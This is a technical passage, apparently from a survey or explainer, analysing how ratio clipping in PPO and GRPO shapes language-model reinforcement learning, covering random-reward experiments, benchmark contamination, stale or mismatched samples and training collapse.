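A bias in clipping can matter only in runs where clipping happens. *Back to Basics* (2024), an early study of training on human preferences, found that the loss was clipped less than 5% of the time on average for every dataset and model it tested. Turning off clipping didn't meaningfully change the reward curves, and removing the importance ratio as well slightly improved performance, if anything. The paper inferred that the policies changed slowly enough for the samples to still come from nearly the current policy.

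*Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) makes the same point about fresh batches, where most ratios are near 1. On stale batches, many tokens can have ratios outside the clipping range, so the clipping bounds determine how much of the data contributes to the update.

A small share of clipped tokens can include a large share of the tokens the model was uncertain about. Suppose 780 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are nearly certain, close to the share of lopsided positions that Park and colleagues measured. If 50 tokens are clipped and all come from the other 220, clipping removes 23% of the uncertain ones. The unchanged reward curves in *Back to Basics* are stronger evidence than the 5% figure that clipping mattered little there, but they don't show whether the two policies reached the same reward in different ways.

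Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested the ratio's weighting and clipping functions separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with two gradient steps per batch, on Countdown, a reasoning task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training became unstable when they removed the clip but kept the ratio weight, whereas setting the weight to 1 and keeping the clip had almost no effect on stability.

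The weight was also unnecessary in three variants of GRPO, including DAPO and GSPO. The clip was not always necessary, since Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, remained stable without it for the 300 steps of the test. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to smaller updates per sample, which would also help explain why preference training didn't need the clip.

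GRPO eventually collapsed when trained with a single gradient step per batch, a setting in which clipping has no effect. A weak penalty for diverging from the reference model didn't prevent the collapse. But Xi and colleagues found training on fresh samples stable, so the collapse isn't inevitable.

Zhang and colleagues propose a gate that doesn't use a ratio. It excludes a whole answer if it is too predictable under the current model, meaning that its average log-probability per token is above −0.15 (a typical token probability of about 0.86). This is almost the reverse of clipping's selection, since it removes confident answers and keeps the unlikely tokens in the others. The gate matched GRPO on mathematics, averaging 26.0 against 25.5 with one model and 34.0 against 33.0 with another. It kept entropy higher on both tasks and stayed stable with one gradient step per batch. Discarding the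 same share of answers at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so it matters which answers are excluded.

The gate's success means that training can be stable without holding back rare tokens, at least in models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Clipping's bias towards common tokens looks like a side effect of measuring change in probability as a ratio.

### Tokens and dispositions

These experiments show a bias among tokens, but a disposition spans many situations, and its probability can change quite differently from that of a single token.

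Clipping can favour one way of answering over another that starts out equally rare. Suppose two ways of answering each start at a probability of 0.01. One depends on a single unlikely token, after which the rest follows almost automatically. The other depends on three separate choices, each with a probability of about 0.215. If each update could multiply a token's probability by at most 1.2, the first would need 22 updates to pass 0.5. The second would need only eight, because its probability could grow by a factor of 1.2³, or about 1.73, each time.

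The same disposition can also be rare on one prompt and common on another. If reward strengthens it where it is common, shared parameters may spread it to the other prompt even if no rare token is reinforced directly. A bias against rare tokens would then do little to slow that spread.

Clipping could plausibly change a model's habits by limiting how much the probability of particular words can increase. For example, "but" sometimes begins a correction, so limiting its increase might make a model less likely to reconsider its first idea. Testing this would require matched training runs with the same rewards and similar overall change in the policy, one with ratio clipping and one with another limit. The test would compare how often each model corrects itself, including on tasks not used in training.

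The experiments above mainly measured token probabilities, entropy, reward and accuracy. Pass@32 comes closer to measuring behaviour because it reflects how many problems the model can still solve in at least one of 32 attempts. The rise in repetition under GRPO is a change in behaviour that a reader would notice. Neither result identifies a general tendency such as caution, honesty or readiness to ask questions.

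## Random-reward experiments that isolate the effect of clipping

When reward depends on correctness, a behaviour can become more common because it earns reward or because clipping favours it, and the two causes are hard to tell apart. Random rewards remove the first cause. If a coin toss decides whether each answer earns 1 or 0, no way of answering earns more on average. If a behaviour still becomes more common across many runs, something else in the training procedure must favour it, possibly clipping.

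### Zero on average

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so when rewards are coin tosses, an answer's advantage averages zero regardless of its content. At the old policy, where every ratio is 1, each answer contributes its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability, which also averages zero. Without clipping, the average stays at zero for the rest of the first pass through the batch, because each new minibatch contains different prompts with independent coin tosses. On a second pass, the policy has already been updated on the same tosses, so this argument no longer holds exactly.

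This average is over many possible runs. In any one run the tosses don't cancel out, so the policy drifts randomly. Suppose a model starts out writing code in 65% of its answers, and every run continues until random drift has made the model write code always or never. If the average share across runs stays at 65%, then 65% of the runs must end with the model always writing code. Chance alone would therefore usually make the common behaviour take over in a single run.

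### Gains in Qwen models

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using GRPO without a reference penalty. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. After 300 steps, accuracy had risen by 29.1 points with correct rewards and by 21.4 points with random ones. Rewarding a particular wrong answer to each problem raised accuracy by 24.1 points. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

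Training with random rewards also changed how Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasoned, raising the share of its answers that contained Python from 65% to 95.6%. The model couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. This tendency is closer to a disposition than a token probability is, since it spans hundreds of problems, but the original model stopped writing code when Shao and colleagues retold the problems with a different narrative.

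Before training, 60.9% of the answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. If both rates had stayed fixed, the extra code would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, a gain of 10 points. The switch to code could account for about half of the 21.4-point gain if code works equally well on problems the model used to solve in words. An experiment without training also supports a large effect, since accuracy rose by 15 points when Shao and colleagues made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python".

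Writing code doesn't help every model. OLMo2-7B-SFT used code in 98% of its answers and got 21% of those right, while it got 40% of its answers in words right. Forcing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to use code lowered its accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. A procedure that strengthens whatever a model already does would therefore help some models and not others, which roughly matches the results across model families.

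### How clipping could favour common behaviour

Shao and colleagues derive such a tendency from clipping. Suppose training on other prompts has moved a token's ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2, and the token's advantage is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

- At a ratio of 1.25, clipping removes the gradient when the advantage is +1 and keeps it when the advantage is −1. The average weight on the token's log-probability gradient is −0.625 instead of zero, so training pushes the token down.
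- At a ratio of 0.75, clipping removes the gradient when the advantage is −1 and keeps it when the advantage is +1. The average weight is +0.375, so training pushes the token up.

With random rewards, clipping pushes tokens' ratios back towards the clipping range on average, which it can't do for a single sample with a given advantage. But a token whose old probability is above 0.833 can't reach a ratio of 1.2, so clipping can only push its probability up. A token with an old probability of 0.02 can leave the range on either side, and if ratios of 1.25 and 0.75 are equally common, the average push is slightly downward.

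The derivation assumes that a token's ratio is independent of its advantage. This is reasonable for these runs because each of the eight gradient steps per batch used different answers, but it would fail if training went through the batch several times. The derivation also gives only the direction of the bias. The size of the bias depends on how many tokens leave the clipping range and by how much.

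In June 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they present the clipping bias as the explanation.

### Runs with clipping removed

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They turned it off in the code, enlarged the minibatch to cover the whole batch, or shrank the batch to the size of a minibatch. The last two leave one gradient step per batch, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. In the main comparison of about 650 steps, accuracy and code reasoning both rose with clipping but not without it. The average probability of the sampled tokens also rose with clipping but stayed roughly level without it.

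Repeating the unclipped runs with other random seeds made the contrast less clear. The runs with one gradient step per batch stayed stable, but they had less opportunity to change because they took only an eighth as many steps. The runs with clipping turned off in the code varied widely, and some reached high accuracy, so random rewards can produce a large gain without clipping.

Another result from Shao and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the clipping explanation. They varied the probability of a reward and found gains of 15 to 20 points even at a probability of 0.001. At that rate, only 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a reward, so a batch of 64 prompts has about one group with non-zero advantages. In most updates, at most one group contributes to the gradient. Clipping then has little to act on, apart from movement left over from the optimizer's momentum.

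Oertell, Zhan and colleagues challenged the reported gains by comparing algorithms on the same family of models. Under random rewards, accuracy stayed flat with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others, and with REBEL, which fits differences in reward by regression. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably, but GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. A bias towards a common and useful behaviour should raise accuracy fairly consistently, so opposite results from different seeds look more like chance drift.

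The simplest experiment supports a bias towards actions that are already likely, though. Each algorithm chose between two actions with the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was likelier at the start, while REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, did not. Memorised problems can't explain this result, because the experiment didn't involve a language model. The comparison doesn't isolate clipping, because GRPO also divides advantages by their standard deviation. But if both actions draw rewards from the same distribution, the division leaves the average advantage at zero and can't create a preference by itself.

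### Memorised test problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation: Qwen models had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave each model the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word on 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B did so on 3.8%. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none.

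They then built a benchmark, RandomCalculation, from randomly generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the pretraining data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on it. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's arithmetic.

Results on AIME, the competition problems from earlier experiments, fit this account. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models' training data, every reward except the true one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. When given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 20% of the 2024 set and none of the 2025 set. But each set has only 30 problems.

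Part of the MATH-500 gain also comes from formatting. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed markup around a user's question, substantially lowered the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model had without the template.

Contamination can explain why a model's existing habits produce correct answers on MATH-500, but not why random rewards would make those habits more frequent, so it is compatible with either clipping bias or chance drift. The clean benchmark is also a less decisive test than Wu and colleagues suggest, because its long chains of decimal arithmetic differ from MATH-500 in more than novelty, and a habit that helps on one may not help on the other.

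### Improvement without clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, followed Shao and colleagues' settings for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got nearly the opposite result. In several independent runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. The clip affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

They also derived a bound on the clip's effect. For an answer of 4,096 tokens, they calculated that the average absolute size of the unclipped objective is at least 17 times that of the correction made by clipping at the upper end of the range. They concluded that clipping supplies no meaningful learning signal.

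A clipping correction that is small at every step can still decide where training ends up, because under random rewards the larger term it is compared with changes sign at random. Suppose each step combines a push of size 17 in a random direction with a push of size 1 that always goes the same way. After n steps, the random pushes typically add up to 17√n and the steady ones to n. The two totals are equal after 289 steps, about the length of Shao and colleagues' main runs.

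The bound also applies only to how much clipping changes the objective, not to how much it changes the gradient, which training follows. For a token with an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.21, clipping the ratio at 1.2 lowers the objective by only 0.01 but removes the token's entire gradient.

The bound's numerical value is also unreliable. Chen and colleagues assume that every token has a probability of at least one in a million. With a minimum of one in ten million, the same formula gives a guaranteed factor of about 0.002 instead of 17. They also use the learning rate for the network's parameters as the step size in a simplified model that adjusts token probabilities directly, although the two quantities are not equivalent. Their comparison of training runs is better evidence than the bound.

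### Entropy without accuracy

In the same experiments, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Park and colleagues also report that standard clipping lowers entropy overall under purely random rewards.

Without clipping, entropy rises even though the average gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the policy being lopsided, meaning that it strongly favors some actions over others. If a policy chooses one of two actions with probability 0.9, and its log-odds are equally likely to move up or down by 1, the probability becomes 0.96 or 0.77, which averages 0.86. Entropy averages 0.35 nats, up from 0.33. For small steps and two actions, they calculate that random changes raise entropy on average if the likelier action has a probability above about 0.82, and lower it otherwise. Language models are usually more lopsided than that at most tokens.

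Clipping thus seems to counteract the tendency of training on random rewards to spread probability out, but concentrating probability may not improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve while entropy rose, and in one run on harder problems the policy became nearly deterministic without becoming more accurate.

They also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. With clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply around step 150 as the gradients exploded. When trained on past AIME problems, QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba, made steady early gains, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without much improvement.

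Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against contamination. But they also report that the distilled Llama's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so the distilled model's gains can't rule contamination out. The result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is more useful. That model may be contaminated too, but it didn't make similar gains, so contamination alone is evidently not enough to produce them.

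### The reward-misalignment model

In place of clipping bias, Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do less damage to them. With 16 answers to a prompt, 12 of them correct, the argument runs as follows:

1. True rewards give each correct answer 1, and the group's mean is 0.75. Measured from that mean, the correct answers' rewards add up to 12 × 0.25 = 3. This is the ideal push towards correct answers.
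2. Coin tosses reward some wrong answers and miss some correct ones. The "damage" is the amount by which the correct answers' total falls short of 3.
3. The damage averages 3, with a standard deviation of 0.87. If 8 answers are correct, the average is 4 and the standard deviation 1. If 14 are correct, they are 1.75 and 0.66.
4. A model that usually answers correctly therefore suffers less damage and fluctuates less. Chen and colleagues infer that it is more likely to improve.

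The third step can help explain why accuracy curves are smoother for stronger models. The fourth doesn't follow, because the average damage equals the ideal push. In the paper's formula, both are n(16 − n)/16 for n correct answers out of 16, so they cancel and the average push is zero whether the model is strong or weak. The average damage is also the same for a model with 4 correct answers as for one with 12.

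Chen and colleagues add that in stronger models, more of the damage comes from groups in which unrewarded correct answers outnumber rewarded wrong ones. This changes how the damage is divided between groups, but not the total. Their model describes the noise in random-reward training but doesn't explain why accuracy would rise on average.

### Identical answers, different learners

*Probe with Participation Trophies* tests this account more directly with two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from after a further 5 billion tokens of a more specialised data mixture. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, and both then trained on each set with the same random rewards, so any damage from misplaced rewards was identical for both. The table gives accuracy on newly generated arithmetic problems, with 16 runs of 500 steps in each row.

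| Source of answers | Learner | Accuracy before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. The evidence is weaker for the earlier checkpoint's answers, because one run that rose by 66.5 points accounts for 4.2 points of the later checkpoint's 4.5-point average gain. The other fifteen runs gained about 0.4 points on average. With the later checkpoint's own answers, its average gain is still about 12 points without the best run.

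These averages don't establish a bias either. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so large enough chance changes will tend to raise the average. The experiment varied the learner but kept the clip fixed, so it doesn't show how much clipping contributed.

In a second experiment, the paper replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included a written instruction to solve the problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random questions have no correct answers to reward by accident and no memorised solutions to recall, so random training can evidently bring out an ability the model already has, at least in some runs, if the prompt includes the instruction.

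### Separating the explanations

In *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that random errors in the reward mostly slow learning. They cite a study in which PPO still worked well when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, but learned nothing at 50%, where the rewards no longer favour correct answers. Uninformative rewards therefore don't always produce large gains.

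The best-supported claim about clipping is that it lowers entropy under random rewards, which concentrates the policy on what it already tends to do. This may have increased code reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the evidence is mixed. The evidence that clipping causes the gains in accuracy is weak, because several unclipped runs also improved, though Chen and colleagues' bound doesn't rule out that clipping contributed.

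A better experiment would start many runs from the same checkpoint, with the same learning rate and eight gradient steps per batch. One group would use the clip, another would omit it, and a third would drop token gradients at random, in the same proportion as the clip does. The runs would use new test problems that the model usually answers with its less accurate method. If clipping is responsible, the model should use that method more often in the clipped runs only, and its accuracy there should fall. If chance drift is responsible, the differences between runs should grow in all three groups, and the clipped runs should not consistently favour the common method.

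It takes many runs to distinguish a systematic rise in code use from chance. If every run started at 65% code and drifted by chance to either all code or no code, a rise in the average share to 80% would reach two standard errors only with about 40 runs. Each run by Shao and colleagues took about 24 hours on eight A100 processors, so one group of 40 would take 320 processor-days.

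## Training on stale samples and mismatched probabilities

In large language-model runs, the policy that generates the samples often differs from the policy against which the clip measures change. The clip limits change relative to whichever policy's probability is in the ratio's denominator.

### How samples become off-policy

A sample is off-policy if the policy under training would have generated it with a different probability. This happens for three reasons:

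- **Repeated gradient steps.** After the first step on a batch, the trained policy is no longer the one that wrote it.
- **Generation during training.** One long answer can hold up a whole batch, so asynchronous systems keep generating while the trainer works. They copy the new weights to the generator only every few steps.
- **Different software.** A fast inference program such as vLLM writes the answers, and a separate training program computes the gradients. The two programs round and add numbers differently, so identical weights give slightly different probabilities. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, can amplify a rounding difference by switching subnetworks.

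An answer can go stale while the model is generating it and while it waits in the queue for training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) adds the two delays. Suppose version 10 of a model writes the first half of an answer, version 12 finishes it, and the trainer uses it at version 17. The tokens are on average one version old when the answer is complete and age by five more in the queue, so their average staleness is six.

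As a result, a single token can have four different probabilities. The table gives an example in which a model asked a clarifying question and training then made that question more likely.

| Policy | Probability of asking | Current probability divided by this one |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, as it ran | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| Training software with the generator's old weights | 0.21 | 1.57 |
| Trainer just before this batch | 0.30 | 1.10 |
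| Trainer now | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The first row is the behaviour policy and the last is the current policy. Any of the first three could serve as the proximal policy, from which the clip measures change. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) splits the gap between the generator and the current trainer into two parts. The step from 0.20 to 0.21 is a numerical discrepancy of ln(0.21/0.20) = 0.05 nats. The step from 0.21 to 0.33 is a policy lag of 0.45 nats, which comes from training.

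### The decoupled objective

Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2022), pointed out that PPO's old policy does two jobs. It corrects for who generated the sample, which requires the behaviour policy, and it limits how fast the policy changes, for which any recent policy will do. Their decoupled objective uses a separate ratio for each job:

$$L = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\frac{p_{\text{prox}}}{p_{\text{behav}}}\,\min\left(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)\right], \qquad r_t = \frac{p_{\text{current}}}{p_{\text{prox}}}$$

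If the proximal policy is the trainer just before the batch, the first ratio is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 and the second is 0.33/0.30 = 1.1. Their product, 1.65, is the correct importance weight for a sample from the generator. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the question contributes to the gradient until its probability reaches 1.2 × 0.30 = 0.36.

Ordinary PPO has to use one policy for both jobs. If it uses the generator's policy, clipping starts at a probability of 0.24, which the model had passed before the batch began, so the sample contributes no gradient. If it uses the trainer's policy from just before the batch, the sample contributes, but with a weight of 1.10 instead of 1.65.

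Hilton and colleagues compared all three versions on 16 procedurally generated video games, with four runs per setting. They held each batch in a buffer for 1 to 32 iterations of 65,536 game steps each before training on it.

- With the recent policy in both roles, training became highly unstable even with slightly stale data.
- With the behaviour policy in both roles, learning was slower than necessary on slightly stale data but more stable on very stale data.
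- With the decoupled objective, performance barely fell until the data was about eight iterations old, or more than 500,000 game steps.

They conclude that the age of the proximal policy matters, but not whether it is the same as the behaviour policy. The results support this when samples are moderately stale. At the longest delays, though, measuring change from the behaviour policy had an advantage, perhaps because it prevents training on samples unlike those the current policy would produce.

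The age of the proximal policy also affects how quickly the policy can change. If a developer cuts the batch to a quarter of its size and keeps ε at 0.2, PPO updates the proximal policy four times as often. Over the same number of samples, an action whose probability rises to the edge of the clipping range each time could become 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1 times as likely, instead of 1.2 times. Hilton and colleagues avoid this by using a running average of recent weights as the proximal policy and adjusting how far back the average reaches.

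### What the clip misses

Li, Zhou and Lan tested the choice of denominator on language models. They trained small Qwen3 models for 40 steps on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from earlier experiments, with three runs per setting. The samples came from a stale generator, which kept its initial weights throughout, or a quantised generator, which used the current weights in a low-precision format.

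The table gives results for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which started at 8.2% accuracy. Deviation is the KL divergence from a model trained on fresh, matched samples, divided by the divergence between two such models trained independently. A deviation of 1 therefore equals the usual difference between runs.

| Method | Deviation, stale | Accuracy, stale (%) | Deviation, quantised | Accuracy, quantised (%) |
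|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, matched samples | 1.0 | 46.5 | 1.0 | 46.5 |
| Policy gradient, no ratio | 345 | 0.2 | 12.7 | 26.4 |
| PPO without the clip | 534 | 0.0 | 336 | 0.0 |
| PPO, clip measured from the trainer before each batch | 699 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 26.2 |
| Discrepancy-lag correction | 1.9 | 31.7 | not run | not run |

PPO's clip gave no protection when the generator was stale. Each batch's ratios started at 1, so they left out how far the trainer had already moved from the generator. When the generator was quantised, the same clip prevented most of the damage from taking four gradient steps per batch. PPO then did about as well as a plain policy gradient with one step, but the error from mismatched probabilities remained.

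The last row is Li, Zhou and Lan's method. In its clipped ratio, the denominator is the probability that the training software computes with the generator's weights. The method's success supports that choice, but the method also takes one gradient step per batch instead of four, subtracts a correction for the numerical discrepancy and can refresh the generator. Li, Zhou and Lan did not run ordinary PPO with only the denominator changed, so their results don't isolate its effect.

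Li, Zhou and Lan also note that an earlier study by Marek and Ryabinin found the opposite, that PPO still worked with stale samples but collapsed under quantisation. They attribute the contradiction to different denominators in the importance ratio. Two experiments can therefore both use "PPO with ε = 0.2" but clip different ratios.

### How a mismatch biases training

Mismatched samples can push the policy in a particular direction even when both actions are equally rewarded. Suppose the generator asks a question 30% of the time and answers otherwise, the trainer would ask 20% of the time, and both actions have an advantage of +1. On matched samples, the gradients from the two actions would cancel on average. Here the batch has more questions than the trainer would ask, so the average gradient on the log-odds of asking is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = +0.10, which moves the policy towards the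 generator's 30%. With an advantage of −1 for both actions, training moves the policy away from 30%.

Subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, doesn't remove this bias. The advantages average to zero over all the answers to a prompt, but not necessarily over the continuations from a given point within an answer. After a sound first step, most continuations score above the group's mean, so training pulls the policy towards the generator there, while after a mistake most score below it and training pushes the policy away.

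Whether the bias grows depends on its source. In Li, Zhou and Lan's runs, the quantised generator's numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 nats per token, while the stale generator's policy lag grew a hundredfold. Lag can compound because a biased step moves the trainer further from the generator, and the larger gap then biases the next step more. Rounding differences alone gave a roughly constant bias, which Li, Zhou and Lan could largely remove by subtracting the mismatch's average effect on the update.

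### Clipping before any learning

If the ratio's denominator is the probability the generator recorded, the ratio reflects both the lag and the numerical discrepancy. The clip can then remove tokens from the gradient at the first step, before the weights have changed.

In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) measured how often this could happen. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 questions with several programs and number formats, and compared each program's probabilities for the answer's first token with those of a high-precision reference.

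| Generator's number format | Ratio more than 0.05 from 1 | Ratio more than 0.20 from 1 | Gradient bias without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16-bit, finer rounding) | at most 0.01% | 0% | 0.4% |
| BF16 (16-bit, coarser rounding) | 11.5–12.8% | 0.2–0.3% | 3.1–3.4% |
| FP8 weights (8-bit) | 34.7% | 10.7% | 11.4% |

Wu and Xu conclude that with FP8 weights, PPO would clip about one token in ten at its first step. That estimate is too high, because PPO removes a token's gradient only if the ratio has moved in the direction the token's advantage favours. If positive and negative advantages are equally common at both ends of the range, PPO would remove the gradient of about one token in twenty. The bias figures are a rough guide to real training, since Wu and Xu used an artificial advantage and measured the gradient at the network's output.

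Tokens whose ratios are still inside the clip range can move further in one direction than the other. If rounding puts a ratio at 1.10 before training, the token's probability can rise by only 9% before the clip takes effect, but can fall by 27%.

This matters most when the model is undecided. In BF16, the largest change in any token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) averaged about 0.26 across prompts. If the difference between two equally likely tokens' logits shifts by that much, one token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.565, a ratio of 1.13. The same shift raises a probability of 0.99 only to 0.992. Wu and Xu also found that, among the 16-bit programs with standard attention code, every change in the model's top choice came from the 39 prompts where the two leading tokens were nearly tied. The same effect could change a close decision about whether to refuse a request,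 though they didn't measure refusals.

### A token sampled at 0.9 and rated at 0.001

An extreme mismatch shows why the direction of the ratio matters. Suppose the generator samples a token with probability 0.9, but the trainer gives that token a probability of only 0.001, perhaps because the two programs used different expert subnetworks. The ratio is the trainer's probability divided by the generator's, or 0.001/0.9 ≈ 0.0011.

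The sample hardly affects training, whatever the sign of its advantage. If the advantage is negative, the clip removes the gradient because the ratio is already below 0.8. If the advantage is positive, the gradient remains, but its weight is only 0.0011.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* uses these same probabilities but gives the ratio as about 900 and warns of a massive erroneous gradient. By the paper's own definition, 900 is the inverse of the ratio. The ratio would be 900 if the generator gave the token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gave it 0.9. If the advantage were negative, that token would keep its full gradient, because PPO doesn't clip high ratios in that case. The generator would sample the token only about once in a thousand times, so its average weight would be 0.001 × 900 = 0.9, which is correct, but its contribution to any one batch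 would be either zero or very large.

In the original example, a training program that ignores the mismatch computes both probabilities itself, so it gets a ratio of 1 at the first step and gives the sample about 900 times its proper weight.

### Treating an answer as a unit

In the same paper, Li, Liu and colleagues tested their proposal to exclude any answer in which the KL divergence between generator and trainer exceeds a threshold at even one token. They still divided by the original number of answers, so excluding some didn't enlarge the gradient from the rest.

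On Qwen3-8B-Base, token-level clipping made training less stable than importance weighting alone. Masking kept training stable with a threshold of either 0.05 nats on the maximum divergence or 0.001 on the average. Looser thresholds of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average each failed alone but kept training stable when used together.

The paper's guarantee of improvement doesn't explain these results. It applies only if the divergence stays below the threshold in every situation the generator could reach, in which case masking removes nothing. The threshold of 0.05 is also 500 times the divergence at which the paper's best bounds already exceeded the maximum reward. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge the first point and describe masking as a way to detect that the guarantee doesn't apply and to remove destructive samples. They recommend checking that at least 70% of answers pass.

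Masking also removes long answers more often than short ones. If each token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the mask removes 5% of 500-token answers and 34% of 4,096-token ones. The policy would then learn less from long reasoning, whether or not it earned a higher reward. Li, Liu and colleagues propose variants that adjust for length.

GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, also makes one decision per answer, but bases it on the geometric mean of the token ratios. In a 1,000-token answer where one token has a ratio of 0.0011 and the rest have 1, the mean is 0.993. If that one ratio is 900 instead, the mean is 1.007. A single faulty ratio therefore can't dominate the gradient, but GSPO may also miss a real change at one decisive token, which a mask based on the largest divergence would catch.

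### Abrupt collapse

When lag keeps causing more lag, training can improve for a while and then fail abruptly. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, varying the learning rate and the number of gradient steps between copies of the weights to the generator. The table shows how many gradient steps passed before reward collapsed; the results were the same for both models.

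| Learning rate | Weights copied every 8 steps | Every 16 steps | Every 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the copying interval and the learning rate. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Longer runs of the larger model with a product of 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ stayed stable for about 1,400 steps. The product roughly measures how far the trainer's weights can move before they are next copied to the generator, so doubling the interval requires about half the learning rate to keep training stable.

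Every run that collapsed did so when the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate reached 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so a lower learning rate can postpone a collapse without preventing it. With weights copied every 16 steps, cutting the rate from 10 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ moved the collapse from step 32 to step 160, and only the next cut made the run stable. An unstable run's training and validation scores could both rise until it collapsed.

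The collapse times agree exactly partly because they were measured coarsely. Song and colleagues recorded a collapse only at a weight copy, so with an interval of 32 steps, a recorded time of 32 means the collapse happened at some point in the first 32 steps. Most settings also had only one run, though three runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at that interval gave identical times. Qwen3-8B, tested at one interval on different problems, had the same stable and unstable products but took twice as long to collapse at each learning rate.

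The collapses happened even though the objective that Song and colleagues state includes the ordinary clip, measured from the generator's policy. They attribute the collapses to stale samples, which they say bias each step in a way that can reinforce the trainer's recent direction of movement. They prove that the bias is at most proportional to the interval times the learning rate, but they assume the reinforcement instead of deriving it. Near the stability boundary, successive gradients started to point in the same direction only shortly before the collapse, so monitoring them gives little warning.

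Importance weighting can break down suddenly too. Its effective sample size is the share of the batch that still carries useful weight. For example, if half the samples have a ratio of 0 and half have a ratio of 2, the effective sample size is one half. In Li, Zhou and Lan's runs with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the effective sample size fell below one half and the policy began to diverge at step 11. By step 40, accuracy had dropped from an initial 33.4% to 0.5%.

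KL divergence on old samples can stay low during such a collapse. Li, Zhou and Lan also ran their method on this model without refreshing the generator. Two of the three runs fell below the starting accuracy and ended up with answers of about 26 tokens, yet their divergence on the generator's texts was about as large as the ordinary differences between runs. The change was visible only in the models' own answers, where about 90% of the divergence from the starting model came from tokens that the starting model had given a probability below 0.001. Refreshing the generator when the effective sample size fell below one half prevented these collapses, and the refreshed runs averaged 51.9% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for training on fresh samples.

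### Adjusting the clip to staleness

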